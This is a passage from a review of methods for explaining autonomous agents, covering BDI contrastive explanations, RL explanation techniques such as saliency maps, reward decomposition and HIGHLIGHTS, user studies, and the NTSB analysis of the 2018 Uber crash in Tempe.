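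The contrastive explanations were shorter, as expected, since filtering can only shorten an explanation. The more useful result is that once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size, however long the full one became. Winikoff reports the distribution of the reductions in length but no overall average. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter in two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

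This suggests that contrastive answers could remain manageable for agents with much larger programs. But the comparison always used a single named foil, so it does not show how much contrastive answers would help users who asked only "why?".

### The human study

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited online. He received 161 responses and excluded 30 from people who failed an attention check and 27 with inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104 for analysis. Excluding people because of their trust ratings could affect a comparison of trust, though it is hard to say in which direction.

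The participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. In one scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was that it did not have a mixer. The full explanation added that it wanted to make pancake mix and that it wanted to make pancakes.

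At the end, all participants saw both explanations for every scenario and said which they preferred. They favoured the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and had no significant preference in the last two. The groups that had received explanations gave them similar ratings for quality and level of detail, whichever kind they had seen.

Contrastive explanations did better on trust. These were the median ratings on a five-point scale:

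| | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places. Either way, trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both machines. In two of the six scenarios, participants given contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly.

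The evidence about understanding is weaker. People who received contrastive explanations felt they understood the machine better in only one scenario out of six (p = 0.04). If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Winikoff also measured only how well people thought they understood, and did not ask them to predict what the robot or drone would do next.

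### When no explanation did as well or better

Most importantly, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the third and fourth scenarios, people who received a full explanation were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who received none. Median trust was also lower with full explanations than with none, but not significantly, so Winikoff slightly overstates the result in the discussion by saying that full explanations reduced trust.

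The two significant results, with p-values of about 0.01, would narrowly fail a strict correction for testing six scenarios. They still count against the common assumption that an explanation can do no harm, as does an earlier finding by Frank Kaptein and his colleagues that people were less likely to follow a system's recommendation when it came with an explanation. Kaptein's group speculated that the explanations told people things they already knew.

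That could well have happened here too. The description of the third scenario stated that the first side of the pancake was ready and that the robot had a spatula. The full explanation for flipping the pancake with the spatula repeated both facts and added that the robot wanted to cook pancakes and to make pancakes. Very little in these scenarios was surprising enough to make anyone ask why, and a participant who had found the action perfectly sensible might have started to wonder why the robot was justifying it at such length.

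Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence, but the details of the explanations may also have mattered. In the fourth scenario, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. Its full explanation included the statement that it had received no new requests. A reader could easily have taken this to contradict the description, and it does not help explain why the drone needed to charge.

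The contrastive explanations also had problems when the foil was not the alternative people had in mind. For the pancake, the foil was tossing it in the air, so the answer was "I did this because I have a spatula." This left out that the pancake was ready, which someone wondering "why now?" would have wanted to know. For the drone, the foil was charging the battery, and the answer was that the drone was not at the charging station. This left out the low battery, the obvious reason for going there. People preferred the full explanation only in these two scenarios.

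None of the explanations in the study included a valuing, such as "I prefer to use a spatula". Winikoff and Sidorenko had earlier surveyed people for *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* and found that they were particularly likely to prefer explanations with valuings, and that explanations with a single factor seemed too short. All three contrastive explanations for the pancake robot had a single factor.

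Trust is also a limited measure here. Both machines acted sensibly throughout, so more trust was appropriate, but the study could not show whether explanations help people notice when an agent is wrong. People's trust in each machine also depended partly on their general trust in technology, with correlations of 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. A study in which the agent sometimes made mistakes, and some of its correct actions looked odd, would be a fairer test of whether explanations are useful.

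### Why the explanations are mostly faithful

These explanations are more likely to be true than most because the explainer reads the same goals, plans and conditions that the agent used, instead of reconstructing a likely reason afterwards. For example, the explanation includes the belief that Ann was out because the agent checked that condition when it chose where to get coffee.

Explainers based on language models lack this advantage. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) used several methods to explain a home robot's behaviour, including a language model that read its plans and navigation logs. They scored each answer separately on whether it identified the real cause and whether it contained anything false, because an answer could do both. They found that giving each part of the robot its own explainer led to fewer false statements than using one language model for the whole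 system.

Even a BDI explanation can go wrong in a few ways, one of which involves time. Winikoff's coffee agent gets one cup of coffee, but a cleaning robot may check the same rooms and pick up rubbish many times. A tree that describes the program in general does not distinguish the second occasion from the tenth. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore has the agent record its beliefs, the plans it adopted and the actions it took, each with a time. A user can then ask why the robot picked up rubbish at time 2 and get an answer based on what it believed and intended then.

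Davies and Esfandiari also use a timestamped log, to find the event that ruled out the alternative. If the owner asks why the robot ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge, their program compares the two plans and finds that only getting one from the fridge requires beer to be there. It then searches backwards through the log for when that condition stopped being true. The answer is that the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge, and only then chose to order some. Winikoff's method would report the missing beer, but not when the robot's belief changed. Davies and Esfandiari have tested their program on three short scenarios, but not with human users.

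Preferences are harder to verify. When the agent takes its own card rather than a colleague's, Winikoff's algorithm infers that it preferred its own. If the agent had picked between them at random, "I preferred my own card" would be plausible but false. In Jason, a widely used language for BDI agents, the agent takes the first suitable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. Winikoff and colleagues therefore do not report a preference in *AgentSpeaX* unless the program contains separate information about preferences. Davies and Esfandiari do not try to explain preferences, so if beer had been in the fridge and both plans had been possible, their program could not have explained why the robot chose one of them.

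### The work of writing goals and plans

This faithfulness requires somebody to write down the goals, the plans and the conditions on them. If something is left out, an explanation can be correct and still omit what the user wanted to know. Debrief needed a programmer to specify which parts of the pilot's memory were relevant and which decisions it should be able to explain. In Full Spectrum Command, the reason for securing the perimeter was missing because nobody had entered it. Programs written in Jason often do not state what each action requires or achieves, and the explainer in *AgentSpeaX* then leaves these reasons out.

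Explanations also depend on the names programmers give to goals. "I want kitchen coffee" is informative because the goal has a sensible name. If the programmer had copied the goal from another program and forgotten to rename it, the agent would behave the same way but give a misleading explanation. In Winikoff's human study, two of the full explanations stated that the drone had a task to guide a rescuer, although the descriptions said it had agreed to deliver supplies. The software selected the factors from a tree and a person then put them into English, so the mismatch could have arisen at either stage.

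This amount of work is reasonable for a drone with a few well-understood duties. It is much less practical for a robot that has to recognise objects in a cluttered kitchen. An agent that has learned its policy from experience may have no written goals or plans for an explainer to read.

### Correcting the listener's picture of the world

The BDI methods select reasons from the agent's program and log without taking into account what the person asking believes. Dennis and Oren address this in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* with a dialogue in which two participants gradually reveal their versions of events to each other until they find where the versions differ.

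Researchers in automated planning have turned a similar idea into a precise problem, which Tathagata Chakraborti and his colleagues called model reconciliation in 2017. They assume that a plan puzzles a person because her model of the world differs from the planner's. To explain the plan, the system looks for the smallest set of corrections to her model that would make the plan the best one under her model as well as its own.

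Suppose the hospital's main corridor takes the robot two minutes and the long route takes four. The nurse's model differs from the robot's in three ways. She does not know that the door in the main corridor is marked as locked, that a lift in another wing is out of order, or that the robot has a new battery. In her model the main corridor is the best route, so the robot's choice of the long route looks like a mistake. Telling her about the lift or the battery would not change that. Once she knows about the door, the long route is best in her model too, so the explanation consists of that one fact.

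If the nurse asked why the robot had not taken the main corridor, Winikoff's method would also mention the door, even if she had locked it herself. Model reconciliation would leave out what she already knew, which might have spared Winikoff's participants some of the repetition. But it requires an estimate of what the person believes, and a wrong estimate can lead the system to correct the wrong thing.

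In its basic form, the method also assumes that the planner's model is correct. If the technician has since unlocked the door but forgotten to update the map, the nurse will understand why the robot went the long way, but she will come to believe, wrongly, that the door is still locked.

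## Agents that learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trying things and receiving numerical rewards. At each step it is in some state, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in a video game, and takes an action, such as moving the paddle left. The game then enters a new state and may give a reward, for example points for a broken brick. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total of the rewards to come. Later rewards usually count for less:

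return = r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …

Here the r's are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives at the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 if it arrives one step after that.

The policy is often a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it to make actions that lead to high returns more likely. Many agents also learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Such an agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

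An explainer can read a BDI agent's reasons from its program, but a learned policy contains only numbers. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. Its Q-values show that it rated swerving above driving straight, but not whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed several ways to recover such reasons and tested most of them on video games.

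### A causal graph for StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues built a second model to run alongside the agent and answer questions about it. Their agent played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack an opponent. They simplified the game to nine variables and four actions.

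The researchers first drew a graph by hand, with arrows showing which variables affect which others, and labelled each arrow with an action. When the agent builds a supply depot, for example, the number of depots afterwards depends on the number of workers. When it trains troops, the size of its army depends on its depots and barracks. The size of the army affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, and the agent earns rewards for destroying them.

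The arrows show only the direction of each effect. To learn its size, the system stores the state before and after every action during training and fits an equation for each effect. After the agent builds a depot, the system updates only the equation that predicts depots from workers. Simple linear equations were good enough in most cases.

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action's immediate effect to the rewards. It finds that more depots lead to a larger army, which leads to more destroyed units and buildings. If the chain is longer, the answer includes only the action's immediate effect, the last step before the reward, and the reward itself.

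"Why didn't you build barracks?" takes more work:

1. The program reads the current state. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and an army of 22, and has destroyed ten units and seven buildings.
2. It follows the arrows from barracks to the rewards, again by way of the army.
3. It uses the learned equations to simulate the conditions in which building barracks would have been the best choice. These match the current state except that the agent has three supply depots.
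4. It compares the two sets of conditions and keeps the difference, one depot instead of three.
5. It puts the result into a prepared sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The finished sentence leaves out the two numbers, from which the player could have learned when the agent would switch to barracks. It also includes the goal of destroying the enemy, which Winikoff's method for BDI agents would have removed because barracks would serve that goal too.

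A more serious limitation is that the graph describes the game, not the network that makes the decisions. The program assumes that the agent built the depot because of its effects. It would have given the same answer if the network had learned to build a depot whenever some irrelevant detail appeared on the screen.

Madumal and colleagues checked their equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II and between 57 and 84 per cent in five standard test problems. These results make it more likely that the agent acts in line with the causal model, at least in StarCraft II, but an agent can behave predictably for reasons the model doesn't include.

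### Predicting the StarCraft agent

The researchers then tested whether the answers helped people. They recruited 120 people in the United States online and split them equally into four groups. The first group saw only clips of the game. The second received short statements of the form "this action is likely to increase that variable". The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version that broke actions into smaller ones.

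Participants in the groups with explanations watched five clips and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken a particular action. They saw the answer in words, next to the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four of the clips involved familiar reasoning with different numbers, and the other four required participants to combine things they had seen separately. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so the maximum was 16.

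| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Effect on one variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

People without explanations scored barely higher than the 8 points someone would have got by answering "I don't know" every time. People given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given statements about one variable (p = 0.034). People given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either group. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed. Those averages work out to about 68 per cent correct predictions with causal explanations and 53 per cent without any.

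Participants also rated the causal explanations higher than the statements about one variable for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. They did not feel that they understood the agent significantly better, although their predictions suggest that they did. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case higher trust would have been a mistake.

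This is better evidence than most studies of explainable agents offer, because the study tested how well participants could predict the agent's actions as well as asking for their opinions. But the participants may have learned about StarCraft instead of the agent. Most had little experience of the game, and anyone who learns that an army depends on supply depots can better predict what any sensible player will do. Scores did not depend on experience, though the researchers point out that their version differed from the standard game. An agent with an odd strategy would have been a clearer test, because knowing the game would not have been enough to predict its actions.

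### Where the network is sensitive

The causal graph requires variables that people can name, such as the number of barracks, but many game-playing agents receive only the picture on the screen. For these agents, researchers often use saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that played games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. Their method blurs a small patch of the picture and measures how much the network's outputs change:

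saliency of a patch = ½ × ‖outputs for the original picture – outputs for the blurred picture‖<sup>2</sup>

The double bars give the overall size of the change. The ball appears bright on the map if blurring it greatly changes the network's relative scores for moving left and right, while a corner of the screen stays dark if blurring it changes nothing. The researchers repeated this across the whole picture for every frame, producing a coloured video of each game.

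The researchers tested the method on agents whose strategies they already knew. They trained some agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Other agents saw random pixels in the same place and had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds played at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps made the difference obvious, because the pixels at the top lit up only for the agents that relied on them.

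Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, in which a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. At first, 35 per cent thought the agent without the hints had the more robust strategy, and this rose to 58 per cent after they saw the maps. All the students saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the games.

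A map is harder to interpret when nobody knows in advance what it should show. One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple form of table tennis, more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent set up this shot, the map was dark almost everywhere except on the agent's own paddle, and even the ball was dark. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked only against that opponent.

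They may be right, but the map doesn't establish it. The agent remembered earlier frames, while the method blurred only the current one. The agent could already have worked out the ball's course, in which case blurring the ball would change little even if the agent had been following it closely. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to change the ball's path or the opponent's behaviour and see whether the agent still won.

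### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran experiments of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. All 46 claims took the bright areas of a map to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation. Only three had any further experimental support.

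They then trained their own agents on versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. This let them turn an interpretation of a map into a prediction and test it.

The best-known claim was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. A tunnel is a gap in the wall that lets the ball through to bounce around behind it, breaking many bricks. The map of a typical frame was bright around the gap. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved when the researchers moved the gap. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on where the gap was on the screen, so it was not evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel.

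The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the agent's figure, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. The researchers reset the score at intervals, made it random, fixed it at one value or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse, to varying degrees, so the score evidently affected its behaviour. But the maps barely changed, so they could not have been used to predict which alterations would harm its play most.

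In the same game, the researchers found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the agent, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. These results contradicted the initial impression that enemies became brighter as they approached, which had suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats.

These experiments show that a natural interpretation can fail when tested, and researchers had tested hardly any of the published ones. They don't prove that every earlier interpretation was wrong, because they covered two games and one type of agent, which had no memory and differed from the agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied.

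### The story a map invites

A saliency map measures how much the network's output changes when someone blurs a patch of the screen. Even an accurate map can mislead people. A viewer who concludes that "the agent is aiming at the tunnel" assumes that the network represents the gap as a tunnel, that it has an advantage in hitting it and that it moves the paddle for that purpose. These assumptions come from her own knowledge of the game.

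She does so easily because people understand video games in terms of objects and purposes. The participants in Heider and Simmel's experiment saw intentions in moving triangles, and a map that lights up wherever a player might look encourages that interpretation much more strongly. Researchers sometimes reinforce the idea. In a later study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) described saliency maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

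The same saliency map can also be explained in many ways. The area around a gap in the bricks might be bright because the agent is aiming at it, because rewards often followed when that part of the screen looked similar, or because blurring it created an image unlike any in training and the network responded erratically. Atrey and colleagues found that some published explanations could not have been refuted by any experiment. One claimed that an agent shot at a diver because it "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. It is hard to say what observation would show that the agent had understood the diver correctly but shot anyway.

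They recommend using maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them. Debrief's experiments on its simulated pilot were easier to design because each fact it removed already had a name. With a network that takes only pixels as input, researchers have to decide which change to the picture corresponds to "no tunnel".

### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition starts from the agent's rewards instead of its inputs. Most games combine several types of reward, such as points for damaging an enemy and penalties for damaging an ally, into a single number. Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the types separate during training, so the agent learns a Q-value for each one. The sum of these is the ordinary Q-value, which still determines which action the agent chooses.

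One of their test problems is a simulated rocket that has to land on a pad. Suppose it is descending towards the pad and can either fire its main engine or do nothing, with these invented Q-values:

| Type of reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | –20 | –30 | +10 |
| Speed penalty | –6 | –15 | +9 |
| Tilt penalty | –3 | –5 | +2 |
| Fuel cost | –14 | –2 | –12 |
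| Closeness to the pad | 53 | 56 | –3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4** | **+6** |

The totals show only that the agent prefers to fire the engine. The differences show that it expects firing to use more fuel and leave it slightly further from the pad, but also to slow its descent and lower the risk of crashing.

A full list of many reward types could overwhelm a user, so the method also finds a shorter one. The disadvantages of firing the engine total 15, and the program adds up the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds this. The lower crash penalty contributes 10 and the lower speed penalty 9, for a total of 19, so these two are sufficient reasons for the choice. To show that both are necessary, the program removes the smaller one and finds the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining 10. Fuel is enough by itself, at 12. The short explanation is therefore that the agent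 fires the engine to avoid crashing and to slow down, despite the fuel it uses. Tilt and distance are omitted.

These reasons come from the numbers the agent used to choose, so they don't depend on a separate approximation. They also helped reveal faults. The rocket's designers had added small rewards during training for things like low speed and closeness to the pad, to guide the agent towards a good landing. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these extra rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even close to the ground, where they thought avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

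The predicted rewards can still be wrong. In a small grid world, an agent trained by an older method stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its Q-values predicted that it would gain some gold as well as the treasure if it stayed in the game. The older method had learned each type of reward as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type, so the predictions included rewards that the agent could not collect together. The Q-values correctly explained the agent's choice but wrongly predicted what would happen next. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used a method that predicts every type of reward assuming that the agent will follow its actual policy. They proved that, under standard conditions, the method converges to the correct values when the agent can store them in a table. There is no such proof for neural networks, but the network's values came very close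 to the correct ones in the grid world, where the researchers could calculate them.

The method requires rewards that divide into meaningful types. It also doesn't explain why the agent expects a crash. To find out, an engineer would need to know which features of the situation affected the prediction, so she would again need something like a saliency map.

### A summary of the moments that matter

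All these methods explain single decisions. Someone choosing between two self-driving cars would rather know how each behaves in general, but watching hours of driving would mostly show her uneventful traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, presented a program that picks out the most important moments, like a video of a footballer's best and worst plays. It measures the importance of a state s by how much the choice of action matters there:

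I(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) – min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

If Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and the best and worst directions have Q-values of 310 and 298, the importance is 12. If a ghost is beside him and the values are 300 and 40, the importance is 260. The program ran 50 games, kept the five most important moments and showed each in a clip of 40 steps, so that viewers could see what happened before and after.

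Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, so that they knew which played best. They showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time and asked which agent they would want to play for them, with a small bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start were particularly misleading about the best agent, apparently because it took more risks early and looked reckless.

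People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen well. In one comparison they did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The researchers suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it has left out.

The most important moments are sometimes nearly identical, so a second version of the program replaces a clip only with a more important one that resembles it. In an experiment with 48 new participants, this version helped people tell apart the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to judge.

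A summary shows what an agent does at critical moments but not why. It also relies on the agent's own estimate of which moments are critical. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar Q-values to running towards one and running away, so the summary may omit the moments when the agent fails. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may produce similar summaries because they act alike in their most important states.

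### Which methods help people predict an agent

Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward decomposition. They recruited 124 students with no background in AI and built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did. One group then saw saliency maps, another saw bars for the different types of reward, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

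At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. Only eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had learned to expect these penalties from random attacks it made while exploring during training, but it no longer made such attacks afterwards.

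But no group got better at predicting the agent's decisions as the game went on, and which group did best varied from one decision to the next. When the agent made a choice that people found counterintuitive, such as attacking a middling enemy instead of the strongest or weakest, every group did worse than guessing. At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations had tried to take everything into account, when "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

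A person can therefore learn to describe an agent's priorities without being able to predict what it will do next. The causal explanations in the StarCraft study improved prediction, but the studies used games, agents and tasks that were too different to conclude that causal explanations are better.

Later studies also found that information about rewards helped people understand agents. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS and found, in two user studies, that decomposition was the more useful of the two for identifying what agents prioritised. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) gave people a harder task, which was to work out an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. Some agents had ordinary goals, such as surviving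 or eating dots, while others were trying to lose a life. People could identify an agent that wanted to lose a life just from seeing that its expected future rewards were negative.

Maps did worse in that experiment. With SARFA, a method that highlights the features most important to an agent's choice, participants consistently mistook one goal for another. Across all the methods, participants chose survival or eating dots in 255 of 400 answers. They may have assumed that the agent had the same goals as most players of the game, which would fit the view that people use their own knowledge to fill in what a map leaves out.

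### Larger systems

Most of these experiments used small problems, and each method has its own difficulty with larger ones. The StarCraft experiment used a simplified game with only four actions, a tiny fraction of the number in the full game. Its causal graph had nine variables, and a person had to draw it by hand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the need for a hand-made causal model as a shortcoming.

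The importance formula in HIGHLIGHTS also works poorly when there are many actions. Almost any state in a complicated game offers some disastrous action that no competent agent would consider, so nearly every state would appear important. Amir and Amir suggested measuring how much the Q-values vary instead of the difference between the best and the worst. Researchers still use the original formula, though. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes summarising policies in text, used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

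Reward decomposition may work better on large problems, because the number of reward types need not grow with the number of states or actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the online battle game Dota 2 whose reward combined more than ten types, such as kills, deaths and net worth. A list of that length is manageable, and the method for shortening it was designed for such cases. But reward decomposition works only if the designers kept the types separate during training, so an investigator cannot simply apply it afterwards to an agent that learned from a single number.

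In the experiments on saliency maps, researchers had to be able to move a row of bricks or change a score and then rerun the same moment. To do this for a robot in a real street, they would need a simulator accurate enough for the robot to behave as it did outside. Language-model agents raise a further problem because they can also write explanations of their own behaviour, which somebody has to check.

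## Automated cars, their passengers and crash investigators

When an automated car hits somebody, investigators have to work from whatever the car and the people around it recorded, because they cannot rerun the same moment with the pedestrian a metre further away. Several other groups need to understand the car before investigators do, and who they are depends largely on how much of the driving the car does.

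### Levels of driving automation

The usual scale comes from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its standard J3016 has six levels:

| Level | Division of the driving | Who needs to understand the car, when and for what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency | The driver, at the moment of a warning, to find the hazard |
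| 1 and 2 | The car controls steering or speed (Level 1) or both (Level 2), and the driver supervises | The driver, throughout the trip, to notice and correct what the system misses |
| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request | The driver, in the seconds before taking over, to know what the car can't handle |
| 4 | The car drives itself in certain areas or conditions and can stop safely if something fails | The passenger, when the car does something surprising, to judge whether anything is wrong |
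| 5 | The car drives itself everywhere | The passenger, as at Level 4 |

At every level, other road users need to know what the car will do next, and investigators may later need to know why it acted as it did. As with the Atacama rover, people ask more about the reasons for its actions as it becomes more autonomous. On the road, however, the time available to answer them ranges from a second to a year or more.

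Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, propose that designers decide separately what a machine communicates, when and how. The machine can show its current state, its reasoning or what it plans to do. A pedestrian at the kerb mainly needs to know the plan, which the car could show on an external display. Li and colleagues recommend fuller information while people are planning or uncertain, and short cues when they have to act quickly. These recommendations are drawn from earlier research and can be hard to follow. In the most serious accident in this field, the car's software had no correct plan or reasoning to communicate until just over a second before the impact.

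### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one employee in the driver's seat as its operator. The system is hard to place on the SAE scale. Uber had designed it to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped, but while it was still under development, the operator had to supervise it as closely as the driver of a Level 2 car would.

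The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, took 20 months to complete its inquiry. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains one machine's behaviour in unusual detail.

The software detected objects using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

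The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, some 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other several times | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
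| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The woman was crossing the road all this time. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because the designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if the classification had stayed the same.

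At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

### Why the car did not brake

By then the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate a car needs nearly 27 metres to stop from 43 mph. When avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than Uber allowed, the software took no action for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

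After that second, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. The operator took hold of the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

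The car had lost nearly 6 mph in the last four seconds because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. Someone who saw only its speed might have concluded that it was braking for her.

"Why didn't it brake?" has several true answers, depending on what the person asking expected the car to do. If they expected it to slow down three seconds before the impact, the answer is that the software had placed the woman outside the car's path. If they expected an emergency stop 1.2 seconds before the impact, the answer is the limit on braking and the one-second delay. If they expected the car to behave like an ordinary Volvo, the answer is that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands.

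Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its own system active, varying the woman's movements each time. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, obtained broadly similar results on a test track with a motorised dummy.

Uber also simulated the crash, using software from September 2018. This version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation resembles Debrief's experiments on its artificial pilot, except that Debrief removed one fact at a time, whereas Uber had changed several things. Among other changes, the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for people who cross mid-block. The result shows that the new version would probably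 have prevented the crash, but not which change mattered most.

The investigation also leaves unexplained how the software arrived at its classifications, though the record is very good evidence of what followed from each one. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to the missing provision for crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it says that the software could identify pedestrians and only lacked a goal for those crossing mid-block. Neither passage explains what in the sensor data led the software to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

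### Records that corrected other records

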